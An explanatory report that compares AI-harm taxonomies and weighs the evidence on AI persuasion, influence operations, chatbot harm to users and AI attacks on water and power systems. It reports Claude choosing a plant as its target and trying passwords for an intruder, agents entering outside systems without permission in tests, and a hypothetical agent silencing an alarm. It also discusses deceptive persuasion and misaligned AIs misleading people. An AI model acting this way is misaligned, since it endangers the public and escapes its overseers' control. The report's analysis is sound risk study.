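*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is observable and verifiable, such as an injury, a financial loss or damage to infrastructure. Intangible harm, such as a violation of privacy or damage to democratic norms, can't be observed directly.

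CSET's terms "tangible" and "intangible" describe the damage that results, regardless of how it came about. They are easy to confuse with the distinction between physical and informational threats, which depends on how the damage is caused. If a cloned voice persuades a pensioner to transfer her savings to a thief, the loss is tangible, although the thief only changed what she believed. The harm to privacy when a hospital's AI system leaks patient records is intangible, even though no one was persuaded of anything. CSET's scheme would record tangible harm in both of the earlier water cases, because residents fall ill either way.

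The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI by an international group of experts, sorts risks into three groups by source. Malicious use covers harm that people cause on purpose, including through manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions are failures of the AI system itself, and include both ordinary unreliability and loss of control. Systemic risks come from widespread use, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy.

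These groups look similar to the top level of the current Chinese framework. Malfunctions resemble inherent risks, malicious use is a large part of application risks, and systemic risks resemble derivative ones. The two schemes differ on loss of control. The international report classifies it as a malfunction, which directs attention to how developers build and test a system. TC260 places its final stage among the derivative risks, together with AI's broader effects on society. Both classifications make sense, because a system that nobody can switch off is an engineering failure, but it might become impossible to switch off only because hospitals, banks and power companies depend on it.

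### Where five hazards end up

The table shows where five hazards fall in each scheme. "Silent" means a scheme has no category specifically for that hazard. The Chinese column uses version 1.0 because it is the version with a cognitive and a real-world class side by side.

| Hazard | China, version 1.0 | MLCommons | MIT domains | CSET | International report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election disinformation | Cyberspace and cognitive | Silent, except for defamation and voting advice | Malicious actors | Intangible | Malicious use |
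| Attack on a power grid | Cyberspace and real-world | Nonphysical as hacking; physical as terrorism | Malicious actors | Tangible | Malicious use |
| Chatbot-linked suicide | Silent; nearest is harmful output, under cyberspace | Physical | Toxicity; human-computer interaction | Tangible | No heading of its own; nearest is systemic |
| Advice on making weapons | Real-world | Physical for weapons of mass destruction; nonphysical for illegal firearms | Malicious actors; AI system safety | Tangible, if someone uses the weapon | Malicious use |
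| Loss of control | Ethical | Silent | AI system safety | Silent | Malfunctions |

Some of these placements are debatable. In the MIT scheme, a chatbot that encourages suicide could come under toxic content, which includes harmful advice and encouragement, or equally under human-computer interaction if the user had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Weapons advice belongs under malicious actors if the concern is the person asking for it, and under AI system safety if the concern is that a model contains the knowledge at all.

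The gaps have different causes. MLCommons has no category for loss of control because its test examines single chatbot replies, which can't show whether people would be able to stop the system. CSET has none because its scheme classifies only harms, and loss of control is something that may lead to harm. The omission of suicide from version 1.0 of the Chinese framework is harder to explain, since TC260 did include a class for cognitive risks. That class covered information cocoons and cognitive warfare, which concern what whole populations come to believe, but not what a chatbot might do to one person.

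## How could AI cause large-scale harm by changing what people believe?

Before a false message can harm many people, someone has to produce it, adapt it to an audience and deliver it to them. Those people then have to believe it and change what they do because of it. AI has made false messages very easy to produce, and chatbots are good at persuading people who talk with them. Reaching people is still hard, and researchers disagree mostly about how much that limits the danger.

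A low success rate at one step can offset a high rate at another. Suppose a hoax about tap water reaches a tenth of a city, a tenth of those people believe it, and a tenth of the believers stop drinking from the tap. Only one resident in a thousand has then changed their behaviour. Doubling either the number of people the hoax reaches or the share of them who believe it would double that figure.

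### Producing and tailoring the message

Influence campaigns of a quality that was impossible in 2016 now cost very little, according to Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer quoted in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). She adds that people who spread disinformation can keep changing a post slightly until some versions get past a platform's moderation. The article also reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks AI-generated political advertising, found 220 such advertisements in the 2026 US midterm campaign, worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The project thinks the new figure is too low because AI use is hard to detect. The count shows that campaigns have adopted the technology, but it doesn't measure whether the advertisements won any votes.

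AI developers try to limit harmful content by training their models to refuse requests for it. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, tests this with 300 harmful and 300 legitimate election requests. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 99.8% of cases. The Brennan Center, an American policy institute, had more mixed results when it tested several companies' chatbots in 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

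A company's refusals also have no effect on people who use a different model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) paired a small model that anyone can download with a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. This made the small model about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model.

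Tailoring arguments to the individual adds less persuasive power than many people feared. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising a chatbot's arguments, including telling it what the person already thought and why. The average gain in persuasion was 0.43 percentage points, and no method gained more than 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The earlier *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) did find an advantage for advertisements that matched the reader's personality. On balance, a campaign would probably lose little by sending everyone the same argument.

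Language may be a bigger obstacle. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, notes that AI systems have more training data for some languages than for others, and that this may hold back fully automated campaigns in those countries.

### Getting it in front of people

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two covert campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company closed in October 2026. The operators of both had worked hard to find an audience.

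The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to write their biographies and articles. Small and medium-sized news outlets around the world published almost 100 of these articles, according to Ahmed. AI made the articles easy to produce, but the campaign depended on editors willing to publish unknown freelancers to reach readers.

The Russian campaign ran a fake research centre in Latin America, largely to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The centre's local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for, and much of what it published seems to have been their own research (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior, but also to forge leaked documents, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind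 "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI put the operation in Category 5 of its impact scale, the first it had disrupted at that level.

It is hard to know what either campaign achieved. Some of the evidence comes from the operators' reports to their bosses, which they had reason to exaggerate. The cases also understate the problem, because OpenAI can only catch operations that use its services. A group running a downloaded model on its own computers wouldn't appear in them.

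Networks of AI-run accounts could make messages cheaper to distribute. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of "swarms" of many AI agents that work together and imitate the social behaviour of real people. Older bot networks mostly repeated fixed messages, which made them fairly easy to spot. A swarm could hold conversations, track which arguments were working and make it seem that a whole community had independently reached the same opinion.

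For now this is mostly a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues say the impact of swarms is "not predetermined", and *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* calls them a plausible near-future development. Anthropic tested how well its model Mythos Preview could run an influence campaign by itself. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the results, the model was more capable than its predecessors but still needed substantial human direction for most steps, and it couldn't manage a network of fake personas effectively. The version with full safety training refused from the start. This is decent evidence about one model, but models improve quickly, so the findings will soon be out of date.

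Even a capable swarm would need accounts on platforms that try to remove fake ones, and it would need real people to read its posts.

### Getting it believed

Most of the recent evidence concerns this step. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. In the average condition, the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points. People who talked with GPT-4o shifted 41% more than people who read a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

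The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions, including ones to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values, and the most effective was to focus on facts and evidence. Emphasising information also made the models less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate, but for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasised information. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

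False claims don't seem to be more persuasive than true ones. When the team told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, also told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are no more compelling than the truth. Perhaps a model that has to produce many claims runs out of solid ones and turns to weaker ones.

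Opinions about candidates were harder to move than opinions about policies, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to a chatbot that supported one of the two main candidates in a real election. In the American part, 2,306 participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of the effect remained after a month, according to Vargiu and Nai's (2025) commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. In the study's Canadian and Polish parts, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

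The paper's supplement reports how people said they would vote. In the United States, talking with the pro-Harris chatbot made people about 2 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than before. In Canada, people who talked with the chatbot for Mark Carney were 8.4 points more likely to choose him than people who talked with the chatbot for his opponent, Pierre Poilievre. That gap combines the effects of both chatbots, so it looks larger than the effect of one. People who talked with the pro-Carney chatbot became 5 points more likely to choose him than they had been before the conversation. Chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stick to facts.

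*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Both they and the AI models tried to persuade members of the public by text. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political subject did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters on how the AI had beaten them didn't significantly improve their results.

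The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. People's sense of whether a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. If this holds outside the experiments, people's scepticism is a weak defence against a chatbot that gets things wrong.

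When the team contacted the participants again five to ten months later, though, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### From belief to action

Opinions cause little damage unless people act on them. The two studies in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured behaviour as well as attitudes, with 14,779 British adults taking part. Each participant talked with an AI model about a real petition or, in the control group, about a neutral subject. To sign the petition, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. People who had the persuasive conversation were more likely to sign than the control group, by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 points in the second.

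Across models and instructions, the chatbots' effect on opinions did not correlate significantly with their effect on signatures. Instructing a chatbot to provide information about the issue worked well for changing attitudes. It also increased signatures, but by less than any of the other seven strategies. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, and prompting supporters to act may be easier than converting opponents.

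Charitable donations showed a similar effect. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also compared an AI model with professional fundraisers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

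Giving away 21 pence or signing a petition is a small sacrifice, and someone who does either won't necessarily refuse a vaccine or join a riot. Lin and colleagues measured voting intentions, which are closer to a consequential decision, but people don't always vote as they say they will.

### Does persuasion in a survey work in daily life?

Most of these experiments paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot, which almost nobody does for fun. Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In ordinary life, people can close the chat window, and other messages compete for their attention. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai say a realistic estimate is that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

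Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by building a chatbot with web search, voice and image generation and recruiting 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users kept an unmodified chatbot. At the end of the eight-week treatment period, some of these users had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

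Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's views normally vary). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical referendum, the hidden persuasion would shift the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21, though the 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

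The hidden campaign had trouble at two of the five steps. First, its message rarely reached people. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the treated users' conversations, and 40% of those users never encountered the message, even though the researchers had chosen a topic with many natural openings and added economic news to encourage more. Second, the people it reached barely changed their opinions. Users whose earlier conversations suggested they would offer more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations, but their opinions didn't change more than other users' did. A brief remark about basic income during a chat about household budgets is much less persuasive than a long discussion.

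Treated users were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Arguing more forcefully might persuade more people, but it would also make the campaign easier to notice.

Other data suggest that chatbots have few chances to influence users' political views. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for a week in late September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude touched on elections or voting and about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom to vote for. Claude users mostly want political information and seldom ask for recommendations, according to Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon concludes that AI is unlikely to swing election results significantly in the near future. He worries more about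 a slow loss of trust in institutions.

Detecting AI's effect on an election result would be difficult because ballots are secret and nobody can rerun the campaign without the chatbots. The lack of a clear example is therefore weak evidence that AI has no effect, but claims of a stolen election would need much better support than a count of fake posts.

### How strong is the sceptical case?

It is a strong account of how people use chatbots today. The experiment by Velez and colleagues used random assignment, lasted for weeks and included both kinds of persuasion, so differences between studies can't explain the gap. But it tested a cautious instruction on one issue, and there are several reasons to think it doesn't settle the matter.

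Some elections are so close that a small shift in votes could change the result. Suppose a third of voters used a chatbot that moved 1% of them from one candidate to the other. The favoured candidate would gain a third of a percentage point, and the margin would change by two-thirds of a point. That is enough to decide a few elections, but the 1% estimate is uncertain, and the calculation assumes that no other chatbot is pushing voters the other way.

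Open persuasion may also find willing audiences. Political campaigns send billions of text messages in each American election cycle, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert operations already use AI for two-way conversations. People also seek out AI themselves, in which case nobody has to find a way to deliver the message to them. Xinhua reports a survey in which one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, though only 1% considered it their most credible source.

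A determined company could do more than Velez and colleagues did, as they acknowledge, for example by training a model specifically to persuade. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* tentatively argues that future AI systems with goals of their own could control much of the information people see, and could mislead them without lying, by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest. We can't learn much about this from current experiments, because they test today's models on people who still have plenty of other sources.

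Finally, experiments on political opinions may not predict the effects of the most dangerous falsehoods. Most adults already have political views, and a campaign has to keep them changed until polling day. A resident who sees a forged notice that the tap water is toxic may have no prior opinion about it, and the notice only has to be convincing for an afternoon, so it would help little if the effect faded within months. However, officials can test the water and publish a denial within hours, which is harder to do for a dispute about tax policy. None of the persuasion experiments looked at a situation like this, so their results, large or small, should be applied to it with caution.

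### Harm to individual users

A chatbot can also harm the person who is talking to it, without any campaign or attacker. Some users may become emotionally dependent on it, and it may reinforce delusions or contribute to suicide or self-harm. The sceptical argument about scarce attention is weaker here, because these users may choose to spend hours a day in conversation. The evidence comes mainly from court filings, company data and clinical research.

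Court filings give the most detail about individual cases. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. Their complaint quotes long exchanges in which, they say, ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods. OpenAI denies causing his death and says the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Such records can establish what a chatbot wrote, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents. But each side selects the passages that help its case, and even a complete transcript can't show whether the person would have survived without the chatbot or how many other people have had similar conversations.

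Company data are better for judging how common a problem is. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company then reported 800 million weekly users, so these percentages would be about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Some users were already in crisis and turned to the chatbot for help, and some may have benefited, so the figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. The estimates also depend on how OpenAI defined and detected the signs, which outsiders can't easily check without the conversations.

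Clinical research can get closer to the cause. Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. They had access to her chat logs, which showed the chatbot encouraging the belief. She had also been sleeping very little and taking prescription stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. A case report like this shows that such a delusion can develop and suggests how, but it can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of sleep loss and stimulants.

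A randomised trial can, in principle, separate cause from effect. In a 2025 study, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different styles of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. However, participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way round. Trials of this size are also too small to study rare events. If 0.07% of people show signs of psychosis in a given week, we would expect fewer than one case in a group of 981.

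It is therefore reasonable to believe that chatbots have left some vulnerable people worse off. It is still unclear how often this happens and whether the harm outweighs the help other people get.

### What would make an informational hazard catastrophic?

A catastrophe should mean something like mass deaths, a war, or lasting damage to a society's ability to govern itself. A shift of a few points on an opinion scale doesn't qualify, nor does an election result in itself. To attribute a catastrophe to an informational hazard, researchers would have to show that the message reached many people, that those people acted differently because of it, and that the damage was worse than it would otherwise have been. A count of fake accounts is evidence only of reach, and a survey experiment is only partial evidence that people acted differently.

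The study of arsenic warnings in Bangladesh by Buchmann and colleagues comes close to the right standard because it could compare deaths in otherwise similar households. A similar study of AI disinformation might compare two districts where a platform failure happened to block a false health warning in one but not the other.

Some evidence should count as a warning before anyone dies. It would be alarming if an experiment like that of Velez and colleagues found that hidden persuasion greatly changed people's views in ordinary use, especially if the changes lasted for months and led people to act in ways that required sacrifice. It would also be alarming if AI agents in a test ran a large network of fake people with little human help and won a real audience. Together, these results would remove the two main reasons for thinking that a catastrophe is unlikely, though neither would prove that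 one was coming.

Slow harms need a different kind of evidence, because there may never be a single event to investigate. To test Simon's worry about trust, researchers would need surveys over many years, in places where AI use grew at different speeds. Suicide is easier to measure, since countries record deaths. Roughly 700,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, so a 1% increase caused by chatbots would mean about 7,000 more deaths a year. A trial with a thousand participants could not detect such a change, but researchers might be able to if they could link national death records to the data that companies hold on chatbot use.

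## How could AI cause large-scale harm by controlling machines and infrastructure?

AI can also cause harm by changing what a machine does, without persuading anyone. A wrong command can open a valve, cut off a neighbourhood's electricity or steer a car into somebody. To cause large-scale harm, a command usually has to get past alarms, automatic cut-offs and staff, then affect many places at once or go uncorrected for days. Hackers have completed some of the steps towards such harm at water and energy companies, and AI has sped up some of their work, but the confirmed damage has been modest so far.

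### How a control loop works

Most industrial equipment runs in a loop. Suppose a tank supplies a village with water. Its floor measures 100 square metres, so 10 cubic metres of water raise the level by 10 centimetres. The tank overflows at 5 metres, and its operators want to keep the level at 4. Every ten minutes, the system goes through the same steps:

1. **Reading.** A gauge measures a level of 3.7 metres.
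2. **Estimate.** Ten minutes ago the level was 3.8 metres and the pump was off, so the controller (a small computer) calculates that the village is using 60 cubic metres an hour.
3. **Decision.** Returning to 4 metres within an hour takes 30 cubic metres on top of what the village uses, so the pump should deliver 90 cubic metres an hour.
4. **Command.** The controller sends that figure to the pump.
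5. **Physical change.** Over the next ten minutes, 15 cubic metres flow in and 10 flow out, and the level rises by 5 centimetres.
6. **New reading.** The gauge measures 3.75 metres, and the loop starts again.

An error at any step can lead to the wrong physical action. Suppose the gauge sticks at 3.7 metres. Because the reading doesn't rise, the controller calculates that the village must be using all 90 cubic metres, and orders 120. Ten minutes later the reading still hasn't changed, so it orders 150, the pump's maximum. The tank overflows a little over an hour and a half after the gauge stuck, even though the controller followed its instructions. An attacker could produce the same result by sending false readings.

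AI can enter this loop in several places. It might forecast the village's water use, which affects the estimate, or choose the pump rate itself. It might also only advise a person who makes the decision, which is usually safer but not always possible. According to NIST, industrial control loops take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes, and nobody can check each decision when a machine has to make one every few milliseconds.

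### Office computers and plant computers

A water company typically has two kinds of computer network. The office network carries email, payroll and customers' bills. The plant network, which is part of the operational technology, carries sensor readings and commands to equipment such as pumps. A hacker who steals billing records takes away some of the customers' privacy, but one who changes the commands to the pumps could cut off their water.

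The two networks therefore need different kinds of protection. According to NIST's guidance, safety is the overriding concern in plant security, and accurate data and continuous operation usually come before secrecy. Software updates are also harder to install in a plant. An office can restart its laptops overnight, but *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that testing or upgrading plant equipment may interrupt the service, which many operators can't accept. The equipment can be so sensitive to unexpected commands that even a failed attack disrupts it.

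Plant networks used to be isolated, but companies have since connected them to office networks so that managers can follow production and engineers can make repairs remotely. An intruder who breaks into the office network may now be able to reach the plant. Some equipment connects directly to the internet, bypassing the office network. In July 2026 hackers targeted more than 100 systems in the American water sector, commonly through controllers connected directly to the internet by cellular modem, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA: A Coordinated Cyber Attack by Suspected Iranian Hackers Affected Over 100 Water Systems*. Many infrastructure organisations didn't know they had left such controllers exposed.

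### Three routes to physical harm

The physical-control category combines attacks, malfunctions and unrequested actions. In an attack, a person uses AI to break into or damage infrastructure. In a malfunction, an AI system that legitimately runs the equipment makes a mistake. In an unrequested action, an AI agent takes a harmful step that nobody asked for, usually while working on an assigned task.

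All three could leave the village without water, but engineers would have to fix a different problem in each case. A saboteur could use AI to write code that switches the pump off. A forecasting system trained on ordinary weeks could order too little water when a festival doubles the population. Or an agent told to reduce the electricity bill could stop the pump whenever power is expensive, and silence the low-water alarm because the alarm keeps restarting the pump.

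| Route | Typical causes | Remedies that help | Remedies that do little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Someone who wants to cause damage and finds a way in | Taking equipment off the internet; strong passwords; watching for intruders; closing attackers' AI accounts | Improving the plant's own AI |
| Malfunction | Unfamiliar conditions; faulty sensors; a model that has become out of date | Testing under rare conditions; limits on what the AI can order; staff who can take over | Strong passwords |
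| Unrequested action | Instructions that leave out something important; more access than the task needs | Narrow permissions; human approval for risky commands; training and monitoring the agent | Strong passwords, because the agent has its own |

A malfunction can be hard to distinguish from an unrequested action. The forecasting system does its job badly, while the agent does its job using a method its owners would have forbidden. An engineer who finds the tank empty and the alarm off may need time to work out which happened.

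### How much does AI help attackers?

People attacked infrastructure long before AI could help them. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, most of them for a few hours. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

A group affiliated with Iran has disrupted equipment at American water, energy and local government sites since at least March 2026, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI and six other US agencies. A programmable logic controller is a small, rugged computer like the one that runs the pump in the tank example. The intruders changed the controllers' programs and falsified the information on operators' screens. At one site, the altered program kept doing its ordinary work but overrode the instructions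 that held the process within safe limits. Other changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns.

In a few cases the victims lost money or had their operations disrupted. The hackers also created a greater danger by removing the protections that stop a fault from becoming an accident.

The July attacks on water systems had more visible effects. Hackers targeted more than 30 systems in Minnesota alone (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). Some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to running their plants by hand (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). Staff prevented major risks to public health by isolating the affected equipment, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. The United States has about 152,000 public water systems (CBS News, *America's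 water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*), many of them poorly defended, so the attacks reached roughly one in 1,500.

Over 18 months, the Iran-linked group went from targeting one manufacturer's controllers to targeting several, according to The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign* (2026). The outlet also links the group to attacks in October 2026 on refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets, meant to spoil the food.

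None of these attacks needed AI, since the hackers could look for poorly protected equipment. But other hackers do use it. In August 2026, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, 2026), another joint warning from US agencies, described attackers using AI to write programs that target a widely used family of controllers. The agencies say AI greatly reduces the time and expertise needed to write such programs. They think the attackers are probably studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. The attackers remain unidentified, according to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026).

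The most detailed public case is an intrusion at a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area of Mexico. *AI in the Breach*, a report by the industrial security company Dragos, examines more than 350 files from the intrusion, mostly malicious programs that AI had written. The intruder got into the office network in January 2026 and told Anthropic's model Claude to explore it. Within hours, Claude had identified a server that linked the office to the plant and rated it a valuable target. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation and tried many passwords, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the plant's equipment.

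Claude's methods were mostly well known, and it contributed speed by cutting work on hacking tools from the usual days or weeks to hours. The intruder showed no real knowledge of industrial equipment. Dragos writes that it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. The company sells protection against these attacks and could profit from public alarm, so its reassurance deserves some weight.

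Tests of planning ability have produced more alarming results. Frenos, another security company, gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps of an attack. According to Sabin, three of the models produced successful plans in about 90% of attempts. Three others, which the researchers considered frontier models, succeeded in only 18% to 32%. Among models with freely downloadable weights, the best foreign one succeeded in 36% of attempts and the best American one in 5%. Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the low scores reflect a lack of ability or a greater tendency to refuse.

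Planning an attack is also much easier than carrying it out. The models didn't have to cope with equipment that behaved unexpectedly, or with an operator who noticed something odd and disconnected a machine. However, Frenos used fairly simple software to guide the models and expects that better tools would improve their results. Overall, there is good evidence that AI helps people find and plan attacks on infrastructure, but much weaker evidence that it helps them cause serious physical damage.

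### What happens when AI is in charge?

Power companies use AI to balance supply and demand and to detect unusual behaviour on the grid, and transport operators use it to coordinate traffic and predict disruption, according to HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* describes uses ranging from dashboards that help staff monitor equipment to systems that manage electricity loads in real time. Operators have recently added groups of AI agents that help people make decisions. A faulty load-management system can act before an operator knows about it, whereas a faulty dashboard can do harm by misleading the operator.

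HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* explains that machine learning systems learn patterns from data and can apply them in unpredictable ways. This makes them a poor fit for industrial equipment. Security Buzz's *AI Is Moving Into Operational Technology* contrasts plant systems, which engineers build for stability, with AI, which developers build to adapt. Even a new set of pumps can start the model drift that CISA and its Australian counterpart warn about.

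The clearest evidence of harm comes from cars. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. The control loop therefore failed at estimation rather than sensing. Uber had also turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and the safety driver was looking at a phone.

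Well-documented cases from power grids and water plants are much harder to find. AI may rarely fail there, or it may rarely have direct control. Companies also have little reason to publicise a fault that their staff caught in time. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the few reported accidents without knowing how many plants let AI issue commands, and for how many hours.

AI can also make infrastructure safer. CSET noted in 2024 that AI can give operators better tools for detecting cyberattacks. A system that spots a failing pump a week early might prevent more harm than its own mistakes cause. A fair assessment would compare a plant that uses AI with the same plant without it, where tired people also make mistakes.

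### Could an AI agent do this without being asked?

Part of the Monterrey case points in this direction. The intruder wanted Claude to explore an office network, and Dragos found no sign of an earlier interest in plant equipment. Claude itself identified the plant as a target and looked for a way in. But Claude was working for someone who had already broken into the company, so the case is still mainly an attack. It is evidence that an agent given a harmful instruction can choose a more dangerous target than its user had in mind.

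AI agents also entered outside computer systems without permission during tests in 2026, but entering a company's network isn't enough to damage its machinery. The agent would need to gain access to the plant's controls and issue a command that could do real damage, and the plant's other protections would have to fail. Operators can do a lot to limit access to the controls. For example, an agent that drafts maintenance schedules needs to read data about the pumps but doesn't need to control them.

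The usual worry is that operators will gradually give agents more access because it saves time and money. If an agent that only recommends pump rates gives good advice for a year, the person who approves its recommendations may stop checking them. The company then loses most of the benefit of human approval, even if its procedures haven't changed. This seems plausible, but how often it happens at real utilities is an open question.

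### Weapons and robots

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones capable of this, though it is unclear whether any drone there attacked people on its own. Such weapons could cause harm by all three routes: a commander could order an attack on civilians, the weapon could misidentify a tractor as a tank, or it could keep attacking after its operators expected it to stop.

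Many of the remedies for infrastructure are hard to apply to weapons. A water plant's safety system can block any command that would poison the water, because there is no legitimate reason to do that. Weapons are meant to destroy things, so their safety systems have to distinguish permitted from forbidden destruction, which is much harder.

A single robot can usually harm only the people near it, but thousands of robots may run the same software, so one fault can affect all of them at once. In October 2023, a driverless taxi from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 cars.

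### The November 2026 outages

Large disruptions also happen without an attacker or an AI failure. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes several within one week. Microsoft's email and workplace services failed around the world on 11 November. Two days later, a network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights from taking off across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had problems the next day.

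The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage, which it traced partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. An anonymous source said that hackers had breached an unclassified CIA system, but that was a separate event.

The organisations that made these statements would rather not admit to an attack, and investigations can take longer than two weeks. But routine maintenance and software bugs are common enough to explain several outages in one week, and a cluster of failures is weak evidence of a common cause. Anyone who counted all of these outages as signs of AI danger would greatly overestimate how often AI disrupts infrastructure.

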